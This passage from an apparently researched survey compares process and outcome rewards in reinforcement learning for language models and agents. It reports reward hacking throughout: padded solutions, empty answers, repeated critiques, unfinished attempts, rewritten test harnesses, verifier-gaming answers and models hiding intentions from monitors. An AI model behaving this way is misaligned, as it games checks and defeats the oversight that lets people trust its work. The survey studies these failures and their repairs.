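| Credit from the sum | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Credit from the minimum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Summing the step scores gives every step positive credit, including the faulty one. Taking the minimum instead gives each step up to the worst one the worst score, because those steps led to the mistake. Later steps get 0 because they can no longer change the minimum.

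If the model pads this solution with two more planning steps that score 0.8 each, the sum rises from 0.9 to 2.5, but the minimum stays at −0.5. A correct solution with scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 has a sum of 2.1 and a minimum of 0.6. The padded wrong solution therefore earns more reward than the correct one if the reward is the sum of the step scores, but not if it is the minimum.

To apply the rule without rewriting the training code, PURE multiplies each score by a weight:

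$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i$$

A lower score gets a larger weight, and the temperature $T$ controls how much larger. At $T = 0.1$, the value used in the main experiments, the faulty calculation gets more than 99.99% of the weight. Ordinary code that adds up the weighted scores therefore returns almost exactly the lowest score.

Cheng and colleagues show how the sum and the minimum assign credit differently, using a wrong nine-step solution from their own training. The solution opens with three steps of thinking about the problem. Under the sum, the first of these gets a credit of +2.54 and the first wrong step gets −1.07, so training encourages the thinking and discourages the attempt to solve. Under the minimum (with $T = 1$), all nine steps get negative credit. The first thinking step gets −0.14, and the first wrong step gets −0.32, the lowest of the nine.

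In experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with the sum of the step scores began to collapse at step 25. By step 80, the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. Training with the minimum step score stayed stable for over 200 steps, and the best saved version reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from an outcome reward alone. It also matched the outcome reward's accuracy on one of the benchmarks in about 30% as many training steps.

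Using the minimum step score delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. At about step 270, the process reward rose while accuracy fell sharply, because the model had begun to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The same failure appeared in every run that used only step scores. Cheng and colleagues explain that their judge processes text from left to right, so its score for such a reply can't reflect that nothing follows it. The minimum may add to the problem, because an extra step can lower it but never raise it, which makes a very short answer safer than a long one.

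Another version failed because its baseline, the average that training subtracts from each reward, penalised solutions with more steps. The model learned to write each solution as one very long step.

Cheng and colleagues got better results when they supplied correct answers for 800 of their 8,000 training problems and kept the step scores for all 8,000. With this mixed reward, training stayed stable and the average score rose to 53.3%. Nearly all of its five-point lead over the outcome reward came from one 40-problem test, on which the model solved 33 problems instead of 24. But the mixed reward also led by 3.8 and 2.7 points with two other models, and that test contributed little or nothing to those leads.

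Even with a check on the final answer, a model could still pad its solutions. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a run with Qwen2.5-7B, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that the verifier accepted as correct. Training collapsed within five updates. Treating such solutions as wrong did not help much, because the model began to repeat itself in ways that the detector missed.

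### Resembling the right action

Padding works by collecting many small rewards, but a single badly graded step can also cause problems. *WorkForceAgent-R1* (Zhuang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to use workplace websites. At each step, the model reads the page and its earlier actions, then proposes the next one. A program compares the proposal with the action in a recorded correct run. Every version of the reward covers every step, so the experiment varies how finely each action is graded, not how often the agent gets feedback.

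The strict version, which Zhuang and colleagues call sparse, gives 1 for the right type of action on the right target and 0.1 for the right type alone. Correct formatting adds 0.1. The fully dense version rewards textual similarity to the correct action. Suppose the correct action is `click('a591')` and the agent writes `click('a324')`. Only three of the 13 characters differ, so a score based on edit distance would be 0.77, although the agent has clicked the wrong thing. The strict reward would be 0.2 for this click and 1.1 for the right one.

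With the fully dense reward, the agent's average reward quickly rose to nearly 0.6 and then fluctuated, while its responses shrank to almost nothing. It had learned to repeat the most common action in its prompts, `click('a324')`. A third version of the reward required the correct type of action but rewarded similarity in the target. With this version, the agent kept writing actions after the marker that should have ended its answer.

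Zhuang and colleagues kept the strict reward, which subtracts 0.9 for any text after that marker. Training with it was stable, and their 14-billion-parameter agent completed 46.8% of the tasks in WorkArena, a benchmark of office work. The same model trained only to imitate correct actions completed 30.2%.

Edit distance did help some models learn the line from *Forrest Gump*, where every corrected letter brings the output closer to the target. But when an agent has to choose a button, a wrong one with a nearly correct label can be no more useful than any other wrong button.

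### Working without finishing

In the web experiment, a program graded each action against a known answer. Many tasks have no such answer for each step, so the designer has to use a judge model to rate whether a step looks useful. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, did this for agents that edit film trailers. They trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates on four kinds of task: selecting shots, putting them in order, trimming them to length, and adding sound and transitions. They scored the finished work with checks against the released trailer, a judge model (Gemini 3.1 Pro), or both, and used a second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to score every turn.

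For turn $t$ of attempt $i$, the training signal is

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}$$

The first term is the GRPO advantage for the finished result. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, compares the turn's score with those of the other attempts at the same turn. A turn gets no credit for the process scores of later turns, so the agent cannot build up a large total as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

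The agent still learned to overwork. The table gives average scores on 81 tasks from films the agent had not seen in training. The overall score includes the ordering tasks.

| Training reward | Selecting shots | Trimming | Sound and transitions | Overall | Unfinished attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.657 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
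| Outcome and process, $\lambda = 0.5$ throughout | 0.482 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Outcome and process, $\lambda$ fading to 0 | 0.804 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

With a fixed weight on the process reward, the agent made about 166 tool calls per attempt, compared with 52 under the outcome reward alone. It looked at more footage, reasoned longer and corrected itself more often. These habits can improve an edit, but the agent often used up its allowance before submitting anything. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. This is likely because the judge considers each inspection on its own, so another one can look sensible even after many others.

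In the fading version, Zhao and colleagues kept $\lambda$ at 0.5 for 20 updates, reduced it to zero over the next 10, and trained on the outcome alone for the last 20. Unfinished attempts fell to 6.2%, still well above the outcome-only figure, and the overall score was the best of the four.

Most of the gain came from sound and transition tasks, where an untrained agent takes 87 turns on average. The judge rated 17% of the untrained agent's turns on these tasks as good and 36% as bad. On the other three kinds of task, it rated 43% to 55% as good and 9% to 12% as bad. Giving every turn in an attempt the same credit becomes less accurate as the attempt mixes more good and bad turns.

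Zhao and colleagues chose when to fade the weight after watching the fixed-weight run go wrong, so a designer with a new task would not know the right moment in advance. They tested each trained agent four times on every task, which reduces testing noise but not the variation between training runs. Only judge models score the sound and transitions. Different models judge the result and the turns, but both are versions of Gemini, so shared preferences could account for part of the gain.

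### Paying for steps only when the outcome is right

Another fix is to withhold process rewards from failed attempts. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method at Alibaba to train judge models, which read two responses to the same request, write a critique of them and choose the better one. An outcome reward for the right choice is a weak signal because a guess is right half the time. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong commercial model, gave a flawed critique with a correct choice in about 26% of cases.

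Wang and colleagues therefore added a process reward for critiques that agree with those of human reviewers. They first measured agreement by recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. The model responded by listing many criticisms, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark results. They then switched to the F1 score, which also counts precision, the share of the model's points that match the human's.

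After longer training, the model learned to repeat the same critique, and its responses became very long. The process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. Repetition can inflate precision if the grader counts every copy. With one matching point and three others, precision is 25%, but stating the matching point ten times raises it to 77%. Wang and colleagues changed the grader's instructions so that it first checks for repeated arguments.

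Their final reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid}\\ 0 & \text{if the choice is wrong}\\ 1 + \lambda R_{\text{process}} & \text{if the choice is right}\end{cases}$$

where $R_{\text{process}}$ is 1 if the F1 score exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. No critique can make a wrong choice pay more than a right one. Across seven benchmarks, accuracy averaged 63.4% with this rule, 62.8% when wrong choices could also earn the process reward, and 61.6% with no process reward. (The paper prints 64.8% for the first figure, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) The rule itself therefore accounts for about half a point. It seemed to matter more late in training, when the quality of the critiques stalled or declined without it.

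The drawback of the rule is that it removes the process reward from groups where every attempt fails, which is where denser rewards help most. This matters little when the model chooses between two responses, since eight independent guesses are all wrong only about 0.4% of the time. It would matter much more on problems that the model solves once in a thousand attempts.

### Keeping the judge up to date

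A reward model that scores intermediate steps can become less accurate during training, because the agent begins to write solutions unlike those the model was trained on. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, regard this as a central obstacle. Retraining the model would help, but a conventional process reward model needs new labels for individual steps each time. Cui and colleagues add that a reasoning step is hard to define, and that a wrong step can be useful if it rules out a bad approach. Building the reward model also requires extra data and computation.

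The Chinese company DeepSeek did not use process reward models in the large-scale training of R1, its 2025 reasoning model. Cheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek listed them among its unsuccessful attempts. According to Cui and colleagues, DeepSeek had reached conclusions similar to theirs. In early 2025, Cui and colleagues also wrote that the leading models relied mainly on outcome rewards that a program could check.

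Their own method, PRIME, gets around the need for step labels. The judge is a language model, and its reward for a token $y_t$ is

$$r(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the probability that the judge assigns to the token given the preceding text $y_{<t}$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. The reward is positive when the judge assigns the token a higher probability than the reference model does.

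The judge starts as a copy of the reference model, so every token reward is zero at first. During training, the agent writes several solutions to each problem and a verifier marks them. An update then adjusts the judge's probabilities so that a solution's total reward predicts whether it succeeded. Like the method of Efroni and colleagues, PRIME learns rewards for the parts from results for the whole. The agent then trains on the token rewards combined with the outcome reward.

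After 240 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for the same model trained on outcome rewards alone. PRIME needed 40% as many steps to reach the same outcome reward.

Cui and colleagues separately tested the effect of updating the judge. A judge that they trained beforehand and then froze started out accurate but grew steadily worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. Judges that they kept updating became more accurate. One that started as a copy of the agent did better than one trained on 500,000 extra examples, perhaps because it learned only from the agent's own solutions.

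Wang and colleagues saw the same decline in a frozen model that predicted their process reward. Updating this reward model raised average accuracy from 54.9% to 55.5% with one starting model and from 62.7% to 63.6% with another. When they updated it too aggressively, accuracy with the first starting model fell to 54.1%.

### How the repairs compare

The corridor example, with a reward of 0.1 for each onward door, shows which exploits each fix can stop. Without a fix, the agent earns the most, 10.1 in total, by collecting door rewards repeatedly for 90 moves and then walking to the goal.

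| Repair | Effect in the corridor | Problem in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 0.1 from each move's bonus and cap it at 0 | Onward doors earn nothing and back doors cost 0.1, so farming loses | Little gain over the outcome reward |
| Value an attempt by its worst step | One trip back brings the minimum down from 0.1 to 0 | The model learned to give empty answers |
| Fade the bonus to zero | Farming stops earning anything | Some attempts remained unfinished |
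| Pay the bonus only if the agent reaches the goal | Farming and then finishing still earns 10.1 | No help when every attempt fails |
| Retrain the judge on outcomes | Loops that end in failure lose their reward, but loops before a success may not | Needs a reliable check of the outcome |

Rewarding intermediate steps only when the agent succeeds works in Wang and colleagues' experiment because a critique can earn the process reward only once. Without this limit, the rule would still stop an agent from collecting process rewards instead of finishing the task, but the agent could repeat critiques to collect more reward before finishing.

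The effect of fading out the bonus depends on what the agent has learned by the time the bonus is gone. An agent that farms the bonus and then finishes would then earn 1, the same as one that goes straight to the goal, so with $\gamma = 1$ it would have no reason to change. An agent that never finishes would be worse off, because its rollouts would no longer give any training signal. The bonus therefore has to fade while the agent still finishes some of its attempts, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

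Including an outcome reward does not guarantee that the agent will pursue it. Gao and colleagues gave a reward of 5 for a correct answer throughout, and Zhao and colleagues' fixed-weight agent also received an outcome reward, but in both cases the process reward was strong enough to pull the agent away from the outcome reward. Dropping the outcome reward entirely also failed. Training on PURE's step scores alone led to empty answers until Cheng and colleagues added some known answers.

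These experiments use different tasks, models and judges, so their results can't be used to rank the repairs. Cheng and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison when they tested a model trained with PRIME from the same base model as their PURE models. It averaged 48.9% on their five benchmarks, against 49.3% for PURE with step scores alone and 53.3% for PURE with some known answers. But the PRIME model had different training data and an extra round of training on worked solutions, so the gap isn't evidence that either way of handling the judge is better.

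## Why do some guides call sparse rewards safer and others dense ones?

Guides disagree about which is safer because they often have different rewards in mind, and because each side tends to compare a good version of the reward it prefers with a bad version of the other. Some agents trained with dense rewards learn to pad their solutions or never finish, which seems to favour sparse rewards. But some researchers recommend rewarding intermediate steps specifically to prevent reward hacking.

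### The advice to reward only results

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning advises designers to reward what they want the agent to achieve, not how they think it should behave. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, condense the rule to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". A driving agent would get a reward for arriving safely but none for keeping to the middle of its lane, which is usually but not always a good idea. The textbook suggests building knowledge of good driving into the agent's starting policy or its starting estimates of value. In Q-learning, potential-based shaping has the same effect as such estimates, so the rule allows some guidance.

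Knox and colleagues made reward shaping, which rewards or penalises behaviour as a hint, the first of eight checks for reward functions. They applied this check to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. Thirteen clearly used shaping, for example by encouraging the car to overtake or discouraging it from changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes could keep a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Of the ten papers they studied in detail, eight used shaping, and none of those eight separated the hints from the true reward or discussed whether the hints changed the best behaviour.

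Another check is whether the reward function ranks outcomes as people would. For nine of the papers, Knox and colleagues could calculate the total reward for a car that crashes halfway through its trip and for one that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total. A reward for progress can cause this. If each kilometre adds 1 point and a crash subtracts 3, a car that crashes halfway through a 10-kilometre trip scores 2, while a parked car scores 0.

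Rewarding only results would avoid this mistake, but the designer could still set the crash penalty far too low. Suppose arriving earns 1 and crashing loses 1, with no other rewards or penalties. An agent that crashes on half its trips then averages 0, the same as a parked car, so driving scores better than staying parked at any lower crash rate. On 10-kilometre trips, the break-even point is one crash about every 15 kilometres. To move it to one crash every million kilometres, the designer would have to raise the penalty to about 100,000.

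Knox and colleagues calculated the same break-even point for the nine published rewards. None demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17, and the most cautious would have accepted 2,000 times as many crashes. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.)

Yang and colleagues extend the case for sparse rewards to language models. They argue that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they "offer fewer degrees of freedom", while every shaping term gives the model something else to exploit. They add that sparse rewards leave room for methods the designer did not foresee, such as a famous move by AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, whose reward did not prescribe how to play. But they acknowledge that a model trained this way can be right for the wrong reasons.

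### The advice to reward the steps

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, recommend dense rewards for speed rather than safety. Their method starts from behaviour the designer already knows is correct and searches for rewards that make each right action clearly better than the alternatives, even for an agent that hardly looks ahead. In a chain of 60 states, it gives each state its own reward. All the rewards before the goal are negative, so that the agent does not come to prefer earlier states to the goal.

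Sowerby and colleagues also found that a badly chosen dense reward can slow learning. A reward of −1 per step and +1 at the goal worked better than a version that gave the same milder penalty, −0.7, at each of 19 subgoals. Dense rewards also need careful design to be safe. In a small grid world, they generated about 10 million reward functions by giving every state a random reward between −1 and 1. Only about 5,000 of these, or 0.05%, made the intended behaviour the best one. Designers don't choose rewards at random, but the figure gives an idea of how few dense rewards are correct.

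Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), of the research organisation Ought, argue on safety grounds that AI systems should work in steps that people understand and supervise directly. They compare this to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed.

Ought gives two reasons for this preference. Some important tasks, such as predicting a policy's effects over several decades, have no outcome that can be measured soon enough to be useful. And a system trained without an outcome measure has no such measure to game. For example, an adviser trained on business returns learns to do whatever raises them, while a process-based adviser learns to recommend actions that a well-informed person would approve in advance.

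In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues also blame outcome-only supervision for vulnerabilities in agents that work on long tasks. Such agents may call a required tool but ignore its output, or copy a reference program instead of solving the problem. The survey recommends rewarding individual tool-call steps.

### Whether more rewards mean more openings

The case for sparse rewards depends on four claims, each of which has exceptions. Every added reward is another proxy for the intended goal, and every proxy can diverge from that goal. More proxies therefore give the agent more to exploit. A check on success is the proxy closest to the goal.

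An added reward may measure part of the goal itself. Knox and colleagues distinguish hints about behaviour from outcomes that people care about, such as fuel costs and collisions. If the weights are right, an agent that burns more fuel to avoid a collision is making a trade-off its owner wants. Leaving out such an outcome is also a mistake, since an agent whose reward ignores passengers' comfort, for example, has no incentive to avoid harsh braking. So the advice to reward results doesn't mean using as few reward terms as possible.

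A proxy that can diverge from the aim in some tasks may be unable to in others. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for every move in the corridor until it reaches the goal. It gets a reward at every step, but it can't gain points by repeating moves, and it loses least by going straight to the goal. Sowerby and colleagues recommend such penalties because they can also speed up exploration. If a Q-learning agent's value estimates start at zero, they are above the true values, which encourages the agent to try new actions. But the penalty would favor the wrong behavior if the start room had a door out of the building, because the agent would lose 1 point by leaving and 10 by walking to the goal.

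How easily an agent can exploit a reward also depends on how the designer combines its parts. Suppose a designer writes ten checks, and each has an independent 10% chance of containing a flaw that an agent can exploit. If the agent earns the sum of the ten rewards, it needs only one flawed check, and the chance that at least one is flawed is about 65%. If the agent earns a reward only when it passes all ten, an agent that has done nothing useful must fool every check, and the chance that all ten are flawed is one in ten billion. Real flaws are rarely independent, particularly if the same model makes every judgement, so the true difference is smaller. The extra conditions that Krakovna and colleagues suggest for the flipped Lego brick follow the second method, since the agent must meet all of them to earn the reward.

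A success check is not always the closest proxy for the intended goal. *VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome rewards as difficult to hack "when the verifier is trustworthy", and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes process rewards as "easier to hack if mis-specified". Both statements are reasonable, but together they compare a sound outcome check with a flawed process reward, so they don't establish which is safer when both have flaws.

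### What an outcome check cannot see

The argument for rewarding steps starts from the fact that every outcome reward gives the same score to two attempts that produce the same result. If the score depends only on test outputs, a coding agent that writes the expected outputs into its program scores as well as one that fixes the bug. More training on that reward will not teach the agent to prefer fixing the bug.

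*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) describes the subtler risk that an assistant rewarded for its users' total satisfaction could steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users rate each action on its own, and later ratings do not count towards earlier actions, the assistant gains nothing from steering them this way. Frequent ratings would not give this protection if they were added up over the whole conversation, because earlier actions would then get credit for later ratings.

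Judging steps requires someone who can recognise a bad one. Uesato and colleagues note that a designer can train a system to lay out computer chips by measuring power use and area, but that judging its individual decisions would take detailed expert knowledge. A designer can also sometimes improve the outcome check, for instance by adding hidden tests that a program with copied outputs would fail. A commenter on Ought's post similarly suggested that people's limited time might be better spent on specifying the outcome.

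An agent may also learn to satisfy whatever judges its steps. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls process signals "potentially less gameable" than outcome signals, but warns that a model may disguise its reasoning to get past its monitor. Yang and colleagues cite experiments by Baker and colleagues in which strong penalties for undesirable reasoning led models to hide their intentions.

### The evidence from mathematics

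Uesato and colleagues ran the first broad comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They counted wrong final answers and also had people look for mistakes in solutions whose final answer was correct. In one such solution, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day."

One judge model learned to predict whether the final answer would be correct, and another learned from people's labels for individual steps. The problem-solving model wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and either a majority vote or a judge chose among them.

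| Training | Chosen by | Wrong answers | Correct answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward | Vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Outcome reward | Outcome judge | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Outcome judge's scores | Outcome judge | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then outcome judge's scores | Outcome judge | 12.7% | 3.4% |
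| Imitation, then step judge's scores | Step judge | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows are the best-known result because they show similar accuracy but much worse reasoning with the outcome reward. However, the second model received no reward and learned by copying human solutions. When Uesato and colleagues added an outcome reward after this imitation, faulty reasoning rose by only 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The outcome reward did not teach careful reasoning, but it did not clearly damage reasoning the model had already learned. The measurements are also noisy, as the 19.8% would be 7.9% if both human raters had to agree on a mistake and 31.7% if one were enough.

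The outcome judge did as well as the step judge. It was trained only on labels for final answers, but its scores agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that mathematics may be a special case, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks, bad behaviour such as manipulation can improve the measured outcome.

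In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder problems and far more human feedback. They collected about 800,000 step labels and trained a process reward model based on GPT-4. When used to select among many solutions to each problem, the model picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes. Step labels also worked better in a smaller experiment that trained both kinds of reward model on the same solutions.

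Lightman and colleagues call process supervision "inherently safer", but they did no reinforcement learning. The model that wrote the solutions never trained on the judge's scores, so it could not learn to exploit them. The judge also scored each solution by multiplying its step probabilities, so an extra step could never raise the score. Ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60, and twenty give 0.36. The padding that Gao and colleagues later observed depended on both adding the step scores and training the model on them.

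Later work strengthens the case against relying on outcome rewards to produce sound reasoning. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught models to analyse chess positions in a fixed format before choosing a move, so that a program could check each claim against a chess engine. Outcome training raised the rate at which Qwen3-8B chose the best move from 21.2% to 53.4%, but the rate at which it chose the move its own analysis rated highest fell from 96.1% to 72.1%. When rewards for correct claims were added, the model followed its own analysis in 97.8% of positions and chose the best move in 53.6%.

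Kim and colleagues also found that outcome training damaged reasoning on GSM8K, where Uesato and colleagues had seen little change after imitation. The process reward used by Kim and colleagues is harder to inflate with extra steps than a sum of step scores, because it is a weighted average over a fixed set of claims and a program checks each one.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows up the result about the outcome judge. Models rewarded only for correctly judging whether a whole attempt had succeeded also became better at finding its first mistake. On agent tasks, three models improved at this by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, less than in mathematics. Agents often fail by leaving something out or gathering too little evidence, so a failed attempt may contain no clearly wrong step. This supports Uesato and colleagues' warning about generalising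 from mathematics.

### Why the theorem on unhackable rewards favours neither side

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe no matter how training proceeds. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the true expected return of a policy $\pi$, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

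$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable, and increasing the proxy return can never lower the true return.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, this guarantee is almost impossible to get. It requires the two rewards to rank all policies identically, unless one gives every policy the same return. Suppose a complete fix for a bug is worth 1 to the designer, a partial fix 0.5 and no fix 0. A pass-or-fail reward gives 0 for the partial fix, while a generous partial-credit reward gives 0.9.

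| Agent's behaviour | True value | Pass-or-fail reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always makes the partial fix | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Complete fix 30% of the time, otherwise nothing | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Complete fix 60% of the time, otherwise nothing | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The pass-or-fail reward scores the 30% gamble above the reliable partial fix, even though the partial fix is worth more. With the partial-credit reward, the partial fix scores higher than the 60% gamble, which is worth more than the partial fix. Both rewards put the three individual results in an acceptable order but get the differences in value between them wrong. Any such error leads to a wrong ranking when a gamble has certain odds. Only partial credit of exactly 0.5 would avoid the problem here.

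The theorem therefore applies to both sparse and dense rewards. If the final potential is zero, a task's original reward and the same reward with potential-based shaping are unhackable with respect to each other, because they rank all policies identically.

If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist, but removing terms from the true reward does not reliably produce one. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot just chooses which rooms to clean, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

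Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never reach the policies that the proxy ranks wrongly, so a hackable reward may still work well in practice. The theorem rules out a general guarantee against hacking, but it does not measure how likely hacking is under sparse or dense rewards.

### Different rewards under the same name

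Much of the disagreement comes from what each source means by a dense reward or by process supervision.

| Source | What earns the reward or score | What judges it | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knox and colleagues | Behaviour that usually helps | A fixed rule | Avoid unless demonstrably safe |
| Sowerby and colleagues | Each state the agent enters | Values calculated from known correct behaviour | Use to speed learning |
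| Ought | Steps that people understand and approve | People, or models trained on their judgements | Use to avoid gaming of outcomes |
| Lightman and colleagues | Correct reasoning steps | A model trained on people's labels | Use to locate mistakes |

Knox and colleagues object to rewarding behaviour that merely tends to accompany success. Ought wants a judge to decide whether a step makes sense, which doesn't require frequent rewards. A reviewer could supervise the process with a sparse reward by reading the full record of an agent's work and giving a single verdict on its method at the end. The CoastRunners boat, by contrast, received points throughout the race, but nobody was judging how it drove.

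Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise. A designer who wants working code and has thorough tests could reward the result, while one who also needs trustworthy explanations would have to check those too.

The ambiguity affects experiments as well. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) mentions a common belief that dense rewards reduce hacking because judging the process leaves a model less room to cheat. But the dense reward in its experiment is the share of tests a program passes, which grades the result more finely without measuring how the model produced it. The experiment therefore can't show whether judging the process would reduce hacking.

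## Does rewarding only the outcome reduce hacking in experiments?

Experiments provide little evidence that rewarding only the outcome prevents hacking. Language models learn to pass a final check without doing the task, and in the most direct comparison, an all-or-nothing reward and partial credit led to almost the same amount of hacking. Task difficulty seems to matter more, because hacking raises a model's reward more when the model rarely succeeds honestly.

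### Passing the check without doing the task

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave language models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a general rule that separates the two groups, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The usual check tests only whether the answer labels the listed trains correctly, and some models passed it by naming every eastbound train. To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and checked the same answer again, since a general rule would still pass but a list of the old names would fail.

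Models trained with rewards from automatic checks, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family, used this shortcut, while models without such training never did. These models differ in many other ways, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model with the same method but different checks. With the usual check, a growing gap opened between the copy's reward and its score on the renamed trains, but the gap stayed near zero when the renamed trains were the check. Both rewards depended only on the final answer, so the difference came from the quality of the check.

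Learning to hack can also affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of models that learned to hack in coding environments from the company's own training. These models also became misaligned in ways that went beyond the hacks.

A rising reward doesn't show whether a model is hacking. Suppose a check accepts 40% of a model's answers early in training, and a tenth of those are hacks. Later it accepts 60%, and half of those are hacks. The reward has risen by half, but correct answers have fallen from 36% to 30%. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that such hacks cannot be detected from the training record alone, because it would look the same whichever accepted answers were wrong. Detecting them requires independent knowledge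 of which answers are correct. The paper also shows that hacking can reinforce itself, because, all else being equal, the more hacks there are among the accepted answers, the more strongly each update favours hacks.

### Why some faulty checks do little harm

A faulty outcome check does not always lead to more hacking. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short programming tasks, rewarding it for passing all the tests. Some runs used the original tests, about three per task, and others used about 105 extra tests per task. Many programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and nearly half of those programs had real bugs. But such programs did not become more common over 400 training steps, and the two kinds of run ended within about 0.2 percentage points of each other on new tasks. Two other small models gave similar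 results.

The untrained models already made these mistakes, and the mistakes varied. In the largest category, Zhang found 55 wrong programs, all different. Zhang adds that the programs read as honest attempts, so they lack the cheating that mattered in Anthropic's study.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) suggests that a hack may be more likely to spread when it works on many problems. Li, Pandey and Chen trained a tiny model, with about 100,000 parameters, on 64 multiplication problems, using a check that also accepted one wrong answer to each. When every problem had its own accepted wrong answer, the share of wrong answers among those accepted fell from about 13% to 2.5%. When all the problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share after training averaged 16% but ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs. With a learning rate three times as high, the shared wrong answer spread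 in all ten runs, while the separate ones still became rarer.

The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so when an answer fails on one problem, the model becomes less likely to give it on others. Training on the other tasks therefore discourages a mistake that passes on only one, but not a trick that passes on all of them. When Li, Pandey and Chen gave each problem its own parameters, the difference disappeared. If this explanation is right, a program that happens to pass three weak tests is unlikely to spread to other problems, but a method of disabling any test could.

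### Partial credit against all or nothing

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) gave a model access to such a general trick in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The model could earn the full reward without solving the problem by writing its own version of the function that runs the tests. Unlike MacDiarmid and colleagues, they did not use prompts or earlier training to encourage hacking. Each training update used 16 attempts at each of 16 problems, and they ran every experiment ten times.

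One experiment compared a reward for passing all the tests with a reward for the share of tests passed (partial credit). Hacking took over slightly later with partial credit, but the difference was not statistically significant. By the end of training, the hacking rates hardly differed, and partial credit gave only a slight advantage in honest problem-solving.

The model discovered the hack about as early with either reward. Any delay came between the first hack and the point where hacking became dominant. The first 50 hacks had a lower average advantage under partial credit, probably because honest attempts in the same groups raised the average score.

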